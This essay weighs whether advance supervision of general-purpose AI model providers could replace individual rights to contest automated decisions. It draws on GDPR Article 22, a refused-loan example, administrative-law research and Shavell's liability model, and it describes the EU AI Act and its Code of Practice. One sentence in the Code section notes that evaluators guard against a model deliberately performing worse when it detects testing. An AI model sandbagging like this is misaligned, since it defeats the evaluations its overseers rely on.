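# Replacing individual review rights with advance oversight of AI model providers

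## Individual review rights and why they rarely reach the model provider

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, or to advise the staff who decide. Many laws give people individual review rights, which let them get an explanation of an automated decision about them, contest it, or have a human reconsider it.

A person's right to challenge a decision can be used against the organisation that made the decision, which often did not build the technology it used. Much new software runs on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Governments have begun to supervise the companies that develop these models, largely through duties that apply before a release or any harm. Whether that supervision could replace the individual right depends first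 on what the right contains and how far up the supply chain it extends.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR contains

The best-known review right is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its first paragraph gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

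Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must give the person certain safeguards. According to Kaminski's 2018 review for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss each other's work, the person must at least be able to obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", express their point of view, and contest the decision. The controller is the organisation that determines why and how to use the personal data. Human intervention means that someone who can depart from the software's output looks at the case. By expressing their view, the person can add facts that the software never had. If the person contests the decision, the organisation must address the argument that it decided wrongly.

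An explanation is missing from that list. It appears only in a recital, one of the interpretive notes that precede the articles of an EU law, and lawyers have argued for years about whether a right to one exists. Kaminski, a law professor, reported that the most recent official guidance in 2018 favoured those who say it does, since people cannot contest a decision they do not understand. (The EU's AI Act has since added a separate right to an explanation for some decisions.)

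Because of the word "solely", a decision normally falls outside Article 22 if an employee with the power to change it genuinely weighs each case before the refusal goes out. An employee who approves the software's result without weighing the case does not take the decision outside the article, and the more heavily staff rely on that result, the more likely the article is to apply.

### Has the Digital Omnibus changed it?

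The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has so far not changed Article 22 of the GDPR. The part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. Another part, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White noted in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can start only once the European Parliament has its own position. KIberblick gave February 2027 as the likely date for that, based on Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The date may well slip. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported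 in *Digital Omnibus* that a split inside the EPP, the Parliament's largest group, had paused the Parliament's negotiations.

The Commission wants to replace the individual right at the start of Article 22 with a rule on when an organisation may automate. A significant decision could rest solely on automated processing only in the contract, law and consent situations. The Commission also wants to settle an old dispute about the word "necessary", so that a bank, for example, could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. The three existing safeguards would stay in place.

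The member states have resisted part of this. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a later draft dated 22 June, appears to restore the "right not to be subject" wording and to keep both the three safeguards and the Commission's looser reading of "necessary". The final position came four months later, so details may have changed. In the Parliament, two committees published a joint draft report in June. It largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

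This dispute is about when an organisation may automate a decision and how to word the protection for the person affected. Neither the Commission's text nor the Council's June draft would extend Article 22 to the company that trained the underlying model.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank buys a lending tool from a software firm, which built it on another company's general-purpose model. The tool reads an applicant's bank statements, summarises income and spending, and returns a risk grade. The bank's system automatically refuses anyone below a certain grade. A self-employed translator who is paid irregularly applies. The model handles monthly salaries well, but it treats the gaps between her payments as periods without work. The tool therefore gives her a low grade, and the bank's system refuses her within a minute.

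In AI regulation, the bank is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A provider is a company that develops a model or system and places it on the market. The software firm is the provider of the lending tool, and the company behind the general-purpose model is the model provider. The translator is the affected person. She has dealt only with the bank and may not know that the other two companies exist.

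Her claim under Article 22 is against the bank, which is the controller because it decided to use her data to judge her application. If the software firm merely handles data on the bank's instructions, it is a processor under the GDPR, and she cannot demand a reconsideration from it. But the right can extend to the firm if the firm itself calculates a score on which the bank relies heavily. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that an agency can itself be making an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender draws strongly.

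The translator's right to a review probably does not extend two steps up, to the model provider. The provider set no lending criteria and made no decision about her. If the software firm runs the model on its own servers, the provider never received her data. Other GDPR rights, such as the right to have one's personal data erased, do sometimes reach a model provider, but they concern data that the provider holds about a particular person. The fault here lies in how the model interprets irregular income, and her own records may not have been used to train it.

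The Council of the EU's June draft would require processors, including many software suppliers, to build data protection into what they offer. But the controller would remain solely responsible for the purpose and means of the processing, so the translator could still complain only to the bank.

Suppose she does complain. A loan officer reviews her statements, sees three years of healthy if uneven earnings, and reverses the refusal, so the right has worked for her. The bank's managers could go further and lower the threshold, send every self-employed applicant to a human, press the software firm for a fix, or cancel the contract. The software firm could rewrite the instructions it gives the model, add a separate check on income, or switch to a different model. But normally only the model provider can retrain the model, unless it has published the model's weights (the numerical values that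 training produces) or lets customers adjust their own copies.

The translator gets her loan, but the model does not change. It will misread the next freelance applicant's bank statements in the same way, both at this bank and at other lenders that bought the tool. Tenants or insurance customers may be affected too, if another firm uses the same model in a product that reads bank statements. Article 22 does not require the bank to pass on what the loan officer found. The officer may not realize there is anything to pass on, because a systematic misreading looks like a one-off mistake when seen in a single file.

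Gillis and Simons (2019) argue in *Explanation < Justification* that meaningful oversight of machine learning requires knowing how an institution designed and implemented the whole system, which facts about individual decisions don't reveal. Still, a bank that tallies the decisions it reverses after complaints may notice that most involve freelancers, and a large bank has bargaining power over its suppliers. This route depends on someone keeping the tally and on each company in the chain choosing to act on it.

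### What has to be in place before anyone can complain

The translator was in a fairly good position because there was a definite decision, she knew about it, and the bank could change it. A review right requires all three conditions, and in many uses of AI at least one is missing.

Much automated treatment is harder to identify as a decision than a refusal is. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in the 2017 article that Kaminski was reviewing, asked whether behavioural advertising involves a "decision" in the GDPR's sense. If the bank's marketing software had never shown the translator its cheapest loan, she would have had no refusal to contest.

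The translator would also have had no way of finding out that a model two companies away had misread her statements, though the GDPR requires controllers to tell people about automated decision-making. The omnibus would relax the general duty to inform for simple, low-risk relationships (the Council's June draft mentions a craftsman and their clients), but not for controllers that make automated decisions covered by Article 22. Even with full notice, she would learn only that software had refused her, so she might conclude that the bank was right. Edwards and Veale worried about a "transparency fallacy", in which an individual right to an explanation gives people a false sense of control over systems far larger than their own case. Kaminski's Jotwell review also leaves open whether many people will use their data rights.

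The bank can change the decision on the translator's loan, which the model provider has no power to do. But the bank cannot repair the model, so only the provider can correct the problem for everyone else. Article 22 gives the translator rights only against the bank.

### Timing and scope

Legal responses to this problem differ in when they operate and in how many cases they address. These distinctions are independent, although people debating AI regulation often treat "before harm" and "systemic" as synonyms. Lawyers use *ex ante* for measures that apply before a product's release or before harm occurs, and *ex post* for those that apply afterwards. Systemic oversight is supervision of how a system or company performs across all cases.

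| | One person's case | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | Refusing consent to an automated decision; a hearing before the decision | Licensing; audits before release; impact assessments |
| **Ex post** | Review rights; a lawsuit by one claimant | Class actions; audits of systems in use; a regulator's order to repair or withdraw a product |

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. It always comes before the activity and always concerns the product as a whole. An audit, in which a body outside the team that built the system examines it against stated criteria, is also systemic, but it can take place before release or years later. Lawsuits usually come after harm. If the translator sues the bank on her own, the judgment may settle only her loan, while a class action on behalf of all the bank's freelance applicants could force a change of practice. Under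 Article 22, a person can withhold consent before a decision or contest the result afterwards.

The GDPR also contains systemic tools. It requires controllers to assess the impact of high-risk processing in advance and to design their systems around data protection principles, and it encourages codes of conduct and certification. Edwards and Veale thought these provisions were better suited to governing algorithms than individual rights. Gillis and Simons reach a similar view with a different argument. They hold that an institution is accountable when it must justify its choices to someone with meaningful powers of oversight and enforcement, which a lone individual with little information and expertise seldom has. They propose that institutions justify their design-stage choices to well-resourced regulators.

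None of this automatically reaches the model provider either. The controller must carry out the impact assessment, so in the lending example the bank must examine its own system. That assessment might reveal that the tool treats freelancers badly, but it would cover only the bank's applicants, not those of other companies using the same model. The scope of a "systemic" review therefore depends on which company in the chain is supervised.

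### What individual review is for

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) sorts the concerns behind calls to regulate algorithmic decisions into dignitary, justificatory and instrumental ones. A review right can address all three for the person who uses it.

The dignitary purpose is to treat someone as a person. When the translator explains her income to a loan officer who has to listen, she gains something even if the officer then confirms the refusal. The justificatory purpose is to give her reasons she can test. If the bank tells her that her income looks unstable, she can produce her tax returns or argue that a lender should not treat uneven income as unreliable. Gillis and Simons distinguish between explaining the rules and justifying them; a technical account of the model would only explain them. The instrumental purpose is to correct error and bias, and the loan officer served it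 by reversing a bad refusal.

Supervising the model provider competes with individual review most directly as a way to serve the instrumental purpose. If an authority got the provider to fix the misreading, every later applicant would benefit, including the many who would never have complained. But this would not correct mistakes that begin at the bank, such as a mistyped figure or a badly chosen threshold. It also would not give the translator a hearing or a reason for the decision, which is why Kaminski argues that individual rights and systemic regulation belong together.

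It therefore matters a great deal whether a proposal would replace review rights or supplement them. If it replaces them, the law withdraws the translator's claim against the bank, or never creates one, and relies on supervision of the provider to keep bad refusals rare. If it supplements them, she keeps her claim and an authority also supervises the provider. To justify adding supervision, it is enough to show that it prevents errors that complaints leave in place. To justify removing the right, one must also show that review adds little once supervision exists, or that its burdens outweigh its benefits, and explain why people who wanted a hearing should not have one.

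Advance oversight meant to supplement individual rights can also end up replacing them without any vote. Edwards and Veale described data protection authorities, which people turn to when a company ignores their rights, as badly short of money and staff. If new money and expertise go only to supervising model providers, the translator may keep a right under Article 22 that nobody has the means to enforce.

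## Why prevention at the provider can outperform case-by-case correction

The argument for preventing errors instead of waiting for complaints predates machine learning and comes from US agencies that decide very large numbers of welfare and disability claims. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer people a hearing before cutting off their welfare payments, partly on the theory that hearings would make decisions more accurate. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied such agencies, came to doubt that theory.

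### Mashaw's doubts about appeals

*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) traces Mashaw's argument to a 1974 article and a 1973 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. A hearing at which each side presents its own evidence suits a claimant who is, in Mashaw's words, "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program, and skillful in developing and presenting facts", or who can get help from someone like that, but few welfare claimants could. The paper also cites a 1965 article by Edward Sparer, a welfare lawyer, who reported that only two of several hundred people who had been refused aid knew enough about hearings to use their right to one.

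Mashaw wanted agencies to look for their own errors. An agency would set concrete standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, keep re-examining decisions to see whether staff met them, and deal with the causes of recurring mistakes, for example by retraining staff or moving them to where the problem was. A random sample of decisions also includes those affecting people who never appealed, which a complaints procedure would miss.

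The Administrative Conference adopted a recommendation along these lines in 1973 and renewed it in December 2021. Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray, who wrote the report behind the renewal, argued in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) that when an agency makes errors on a large scale, individual appeals leave many of them undetected. They describe a Social Security Administration tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error. Very few decisions reach a court. In *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, Gelbach and Marcus (2018) put the share at 3% for Social Security's administrative law judges and about 0.03% for Medicare's hearings office, although they still defend court review.

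Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, used rough figures to consider how much an agency should spend on getting decisions right. A disability claim was worth about $30,000 on average, and the Social Security Administration spent less than $500 deciding it. If one more claim in every hundred were decided correctly, the average gain would be $300 per claim, so by the simplest reckoning the agency could spend 60% more and break even.

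Mashaw distrusted that calculation, because a benefit payment moves money from taxpayers to a claimant and the harm from an error depends on who the claimant is. Wrongly refusing someone with a severe disability does great damage. In a borderline case, where either answer is defensible, an error does society little harm and is expensive to find. Quality checks should therefore concentrate on clear errors. For borderline cases, Mashaw thought a hearing before an independent judge served mainly to make the outcome legitimate, and sampling files does not do that for the person refused.

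Mashaw's 1983 book *Bureaucratic Justice*, about the same disability programme, was more critical of the usual concerns of administrative law. It described them as showing a "sure instinct for the capillary", since most claims were never appealed, and defended well-managed bureaucracy as a form of justice in its own right.

In *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, Greenberg (1984) called Mashaw's book "a dangerous work". Greenberg was the judge in charge of a Social Security hearings office and so had a stake, but the objections have some force. Appeals were no longer a minor part of the system: claimants were requesting around 320,000 hearings, and judges awarded benefits in more than 53% of the cases they reviewed. Individual judges' award rates ranged from 10% to 90%, which Greenberg found as indefensible as Mashaw did. Greenberg proposed publishing appeal decisions as binding precedents, so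 that one person's challenge would settle the same point for later claimants.

Individual review can be an alternative to supervision from above if later decision-makers have to follow its results, because each decision then affects other cases. Article 22 of the GDPR contains no such requirement, so a loan officer's decision in a translator's favour does not bind even the colleague who handles the next freelancer's complaint.

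### A quality programme that did not improve quality

The first rigorous test of whether quality management does better than appeals came from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board hears cases from US veterans whose benefit claims the Department of Veterans Affairs has refused. In 1998 it set up a Quality Review programme, which picked draft decisions at random, about 5% at first count and up to 10% in some periods, and sent them to a team of experienced attorneys. If an attorney found a legal error, the team wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it.

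Cases were selected for Quality Review at random, which created a natural experiment, since the checked and unchecked cases should have been alike in every other way. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) used data on more than 500,000 cases and found that those that went through Quality Review fared no better than those that did not. Ames had once run the board's quality review office. A companion paper, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

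The explanation is that the board's reviewers used a very lenient definition of error. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Ho works, reports that the board told Congress and the public for more than a decade that 91 to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. The board's funding depended in part on its performance figures, and a stricter review would have made those figures worse.

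That three-quarters figure is hard to reconcile with 94% accuracy, though it does not mean that most of the board's decisions were wrong. Veterans with good grounds are more likely to appeal, and a court may send a case back because the board explained its decision badly, even if the veteran then loses again. The problem continued after the study. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the court had returned about 80% of appealed decisions over three years, and that the board had lost data, so nobody could verify its accuracy rates for two of the four years examined. As of March 2025, the board had still not fully carried out GAO's recommendation to investigate the causes of its most common errors. By July 2025, it had written procedures for calculating its accuracy rate.

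The experiment is strong evidence that the extra check did little for the cases that received it. But it would miss any improvement shared by checked and unchecked cases, which could have happened if judges wrote every draft more carefully in case the reviewers picked it. It also did not test Mashaw's full proposal, because the board skipped much of it. The board sampled decisions and counted errors, but GAO found that it had not fully analysed trends or underlying causes, which was the part of the proposal meant to prevent future mistakes.

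So the study shows more about an organisation that grades itself than about prevention. Ames and colleagues conclude that neither courts nor internal management will fix the problem alone, and they call for a mix of outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and better management. A company that develops AI models has similar reasons to report good numbers. The researchers could look beyond the board's figures only because veterans had a right to take their cases to an outside court.

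### From benefit claims to algorithms

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale point out in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while the harm from an algorithm typically comes from how it classifies groups. Their *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) explains why this defeats individual challenges. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of freelancers and 12% of salaried applicants with the same repayment record. Each refusal may look reasonable, and even a good explanation of one would not reveal the gap, because finding it requires comparing all the applicants.

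Edwards and Veale point out that even the existing right to ask a company for one's own data takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders have used it effectively. An explanation may also come too late to help the person who sought it. Besides the GDPR's design and assessment duties, they favour letting regulators and campaign groups examine a system "in the round". They would still keep individual rights, which in their view "deserve a firm place in the toolbox".

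Evelyn Douek, who studies how online platforms police speech, is more critical of individual review. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers picture moderation as a series of small court cases and so keep giving users more rights to have individual posts reconsidered. Douek says this produces "accountability theatre" at the scale on which platforms work. Douek argues that the law should instead regulate the choices that matter, which companies make earlier, when they design automated filters and decide which kinds of mistake they would rather make. A Jotwell reviewer noted that the paper draws its lessons from administrative law instead of the courts, which is the direction Mashaw had taken with disability claims.

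Kate Klonick, another scholar of platform governance, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick 2023). Klonick spends much of the reply accusing Douek of caricaturing earlier research. The more important objection here is that an approach that treats every part of a system as connected should not discard individual decisions and the procedures for challenging them, which are also parts of the system. Klonick also worried that an either-or framing would risk procedural protections that users had only recently won, in return for a government agency with power over the least visible parts of online speech. Douek's abstract does not call for ending user appeals (a later section looks at how they work), but a legislator who has read that individual review is theatre may see little reason to fund it.

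Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that having a human involved makes a faulty algorithm look safe, which lets agencies and their suppliers escape blame. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm. Few governments seem to have been persuaded. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy.

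Green's findings apply less directly to Article 22 than they may seem to. An official who reviews a stream of software recommendations has little information beyond the recommendations themselves. A loan officer handling a complaint also has new facts and a specific objection, and so can probably review the decision better, though only for the people who complain.

Mashaw and Green wrote about the agency that makes the decision, Douek about the platform, and Edwards and Veale mostly about the organisation that controls the data. None of them argued specifically for supervising the developer of a general-purpose model. Extending their arguments to the model provider requires another premise, that many deployers' errors have a common source in the model. This is true of the misread freelance income. Repairing the model is so valuable because the repair reaches every company that uses it, but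 a bad repair also harms people at all those companies. For example, a model retrained to read irregular earnings better might read foreign payslips worse.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows why prevention looks attractive. Suppose lenders using one model make 1,000,000 decisions in a year, and 5% of them, or 50,000, are wrong. If 4% of the people wronged contest the decision, and 60% of those 2,000 complaints succeed, individual review corrects 1,200 errors and leaves 48,800.

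Suppose the provider improves the model and the error rate drops to 4%. That prevents 10,000 errors, more than eight times as many as review corrected, and 40,000 remain.

| | Wrong at first | Corrected on review | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual review only | 50,000 | 1,200 | 48,800 |
| Upstream fix only | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Both | 40,000 | 960 | 39,040 |

With both in place, 4% of the remaining 40,000 contest and 60% of those succeed, so review corrects another 960. This adds little to the total, but only review helps those 960 people, because the upstream fix did not prevent the errors in their cases.

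Whether prevention outperforms review depends heavily on how many people complain. Review would correct 10,000 errors if a third of those wronged contested, and 30,000 if all of them did, three times as many as the upstream fix prevents. Better notice and free help with complaints could narrow the gap, but raising the share who contest from 4% to a third would be difficult. At 4%, review corrects 1,200 errors, which the provider could match by lowering the error rate from 5% to 4.88%.

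The comparison in the table also depends on the upstream fix working. If supervising the provider changed nothing, as happened with the veterans' programme, the 1,200 corrections would be the only improvement. A net reduction of 10,000 errors could also leave some people worse off. If the provider removed 12,000 old errors but introduced 2,000 new ones, 2,000 more people would be wrongly refused despite the overall improvement.

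### Shavell's model

The provider might make the fix anyway to avoid complaints and lawsuits. In two 1984 articles, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* and *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, the economist Steven Shavell compared rules that require precautions in advance with liability, which lets victims sue for damages afterwards.

Let x be what a firm spends on precautions, p(x) the probability that it causes harm after spending that much, and h the size of the harm in money. More spending lowers the probability. Society is best off when the firm picks the x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

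x + p(x)h

The sum is the cost of the precautions plus the harm to be expected despite them. If the firm had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would face exactly this sum and would choose the right level by itself. But some victims never sue, and a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. If q is the probability that the firm faces a suit when it has caused harm, and w is the value of its assets, then it minimises something else:

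x + q p(x) min(h, w)

Here min(h, w) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the firm's assets, w. If q is below one or w is below h, the firm counts only part of the harm and will tend to spend too little on preventing it.

Suppose a precaution costs a firm 300 and cuts the risk of a 10,000 harm from 10% to 5%. It reduces the expected harm by 500, from 1,000 to 500, so the firm should take it. But if only 40% of victims sue, the firm's expected payments fall by just 200, from 400 to 200, and the firm skips the precaution. At least 60% of victims would have to sue for the firm to break even. A shortage of assets has the same effect. If every victim sued but the firm owned only 5,000, the precaution would save the firm 250, which is still less than it costs.

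An individual review right gives a firm even less reason to take care than the model implies, because a successful review usually changes the decision without awarding damages. The bank spends an hour of a loan officer's time on the translator's complaint, and the model provider spends nothing.

### When to regulate and when to rely on lawsuits

Shavell identified four factors that determine which tool works better, one of which is who knows more about the risk. A firm usually knows its own activity better than a regulator does, and liability lets it act on that knowledge, whereas a regulator has to write rules with the information it has. Model providers know more than an authority does about how they trained their models, but they may know much less about what customers do with them. Liability placed on the provider therefore does not always put the decision with the best-informed party.

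The second factor is whether the firm could pay for the harm. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company whose assets would cover only a fraction of the damage. A rich provider can easily compensate a thousand refused borrowers, but it might not be able to pay for a disaster, and a start-up might struggle to pay for much less. This is a reason to set rules in advance for the largest risks.

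Those who cause harm may also escape suit altogether, because victims may not know that they were harmed or who harmed them, or because each victim's loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. All of this applies to both the translator and the model provider. Of Shavell's four considerations, the chance of escaping suit most strongly supports regulating model providers.

Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check every firm, including the careful ones. That advantage shrinks if the harms are numerous and small, because it is expensive to process, for example, 50,000 separate claims about the same fault to learn that the model needs repair.

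The weakness of regulation is that it can require the same precaution from firms whose errors cause different amounts of harm. In the example, the precaution cuts the risk by five percentage points for 300, so it is worth taking only where the harm exceeds 6,000. If a regulator who can't tell firms apart requires it of everyone, a firm whose errors cause a harm of 3,000 spends 300 to prevent an expected loss of 150, leaving society 150 worse off. General-purpose models raise this problem because the same model may help one customer sort holiday photographs and another decide who gets a mortgage. If the provider can make a repair once for all customers, the waste may be slight. But if a rule requires checks for every product built on the model, the low-risk products bear a cost that their risks do not justify.

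### Using both

Shavell concluded that regulation and liability generally work better together than either does alone, because they have different defects. Regulators lack information, and liability is too weak when victims don't sue or firms can't pay.

To extend the example, suppose half the firms can cause a harm of 10,000 and half a harm of 3,000, and that 70% of victims sue. The high-harm firms now save 350 in expected payments by taking the precaution, which costs 300, so they take it voluntarily. The low-harm firms would save only 105, so they don't take it, which is the right choice for them. Lawsuits therefore lead only the high-harm firms to take the precaution, without the regulator needing to know which firms those are.

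The example can also include a basic check that costs 50 and lowers the risk at any firm by a further two percentage points. At a low-harm firm, the check prevents an expected loss of 60, so it is worth doing, but the firm would save only 42 in payments and therefore skips it. A rule requiring every firm to do the basic check solves this problem without forcing the expensive precaution on firms that do not need it. The prospect of being sued then leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the rule requires.

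Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). Under negligence law, a firm pays only if a court finds that it was careless. A firm often can't tell in advance how much care a court will demand, and if that uncertainty is large enough, it may take too little. A minimum standard limits how far it can fall short. This seems relevant to general-purpose models, because courts have had little opportunity to settle what counts as carelessness in training one.

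In both analyses, the best minimum standard is lower when firms also face lawsuits than when regulation is the only control. A legislature that removed people's claims without raising the provider's duties would therefore leave those duties too low. It would need stricter rules to make up for the missing lawsuits, and the stricter a uniform rule is, the more unnecessary precautions it requires from firms that pose little risk.

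## What the EU AI Act requires of providers of systemic-risk models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets minimum standards for companies that develop general-purpose models, and stricter ones for the few that develop the most advanced. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released on or after that date, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change these dates, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but they postponed other rules that matter to loan applicants.

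The Act leaves Article 22 of the GDPR in place, so on paper the provider's duties supplement a person's right to contest a decision.

### Which models count

The stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model.

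The European Commission's online edition of *Article 51* gives the classification rule as amended in July 2026. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

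Engineers often estimate training compute, C, with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same text takes about 1.08 × 10^25, which is above it.

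A developer usually decides on both numbers before training begins, so it can tell in advance that its model will cross the threshold. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

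A company that adapts another company's model rarely becomes a model provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the adaptation would have to use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The software firm that built the translator's lending tool could therefore tune the model on thousands of bank statements without taking on any of these duties.

### Is training compute the right test?

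Training compute is a crude measure of danger. The models with 100 billion and 120 billion parameters would probably behave similarly, but the presumption covers only the larger one. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a capable model may stay below the threshold. The threshold may also cover models that are no longer close to the most advanced. The compute figure also excludes capabilities a model can gain after training from better tools or more computing time per answer.

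For a loan applicant, the number of lenders that use a model matters more than the compute used to train it. A mid-sized model that reads bank statements for half of Europe's lenders could harm more freelancers than a frontier model that hardly any lender uses.

The main argument for the threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. The calculation also leaves less room for dispute than test results. The threshold creates only a presumption, which providers can rebut, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Article 51 obliges the Commission to change the figure when technology makes that necessary. As of July 2026 it was still 10^25.

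Those are good answers to the complaint that the number is arbitrary, but they are less convincing for the mid-sized lending model. The criteria for designation include reach, such as the number of business users, but the Commission would have to notice the model and then show that its impact was equivalent to that of the most advanced models.

### What every provider must document

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also provide information to companies that want to build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the amended text of the article.

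The information for other companies matters most to the translator. According to the European Commission's FAQ, this information should help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It includes the model's intended tasks and the type, origin and curation of its training and testing data. Providers must supply it without waiting for a request.

Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from both sets of documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

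Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and guard against attacks on the model and the computers that hold it. The Act states these duties briefly, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted. Providers can follow the Code to show compliance until a formal European standard exists.

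### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic-risk models. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Most providers subject to the systemic-risk duties have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

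Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, gave its reasons in July 2025, writing that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported. The European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means explaining to the Commission why its own methods are good enough. Meta could start from its Frontier AI Framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares with the Code's measures, along with other companies' safety policies. But it would first have to defend its choice of method, whereas the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Even for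 signatories, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance under the Code.

### From the framework to the release decision

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. The first is to write a framework that describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, who is responsible, and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It must then review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

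The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles that a provider must assign under the Code's part on responsibility: overseeing the risk process, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that the process is adequate. In the Code's recommended arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development.

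Next the provider identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. It must always include four specified risks and follow a set procedure to look for others. For each risk, the provider describes how harm could occur, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a label such as "moderate".

The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. They have to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and guard against it performing worse on purpose because it detects that it is being tested. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

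The provider then compares the results with its acceptance criteria. These are normally tiers of measurable capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider must allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider can't proceed until it has dealt with the problem and repeated the assessment. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, filter the model's answers, train it to refuse some requests, or open it only to vetted users at first. It must also secure the weights, since a thief could run a stolen copy without these safeguards.

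### Who decides what is acceptable

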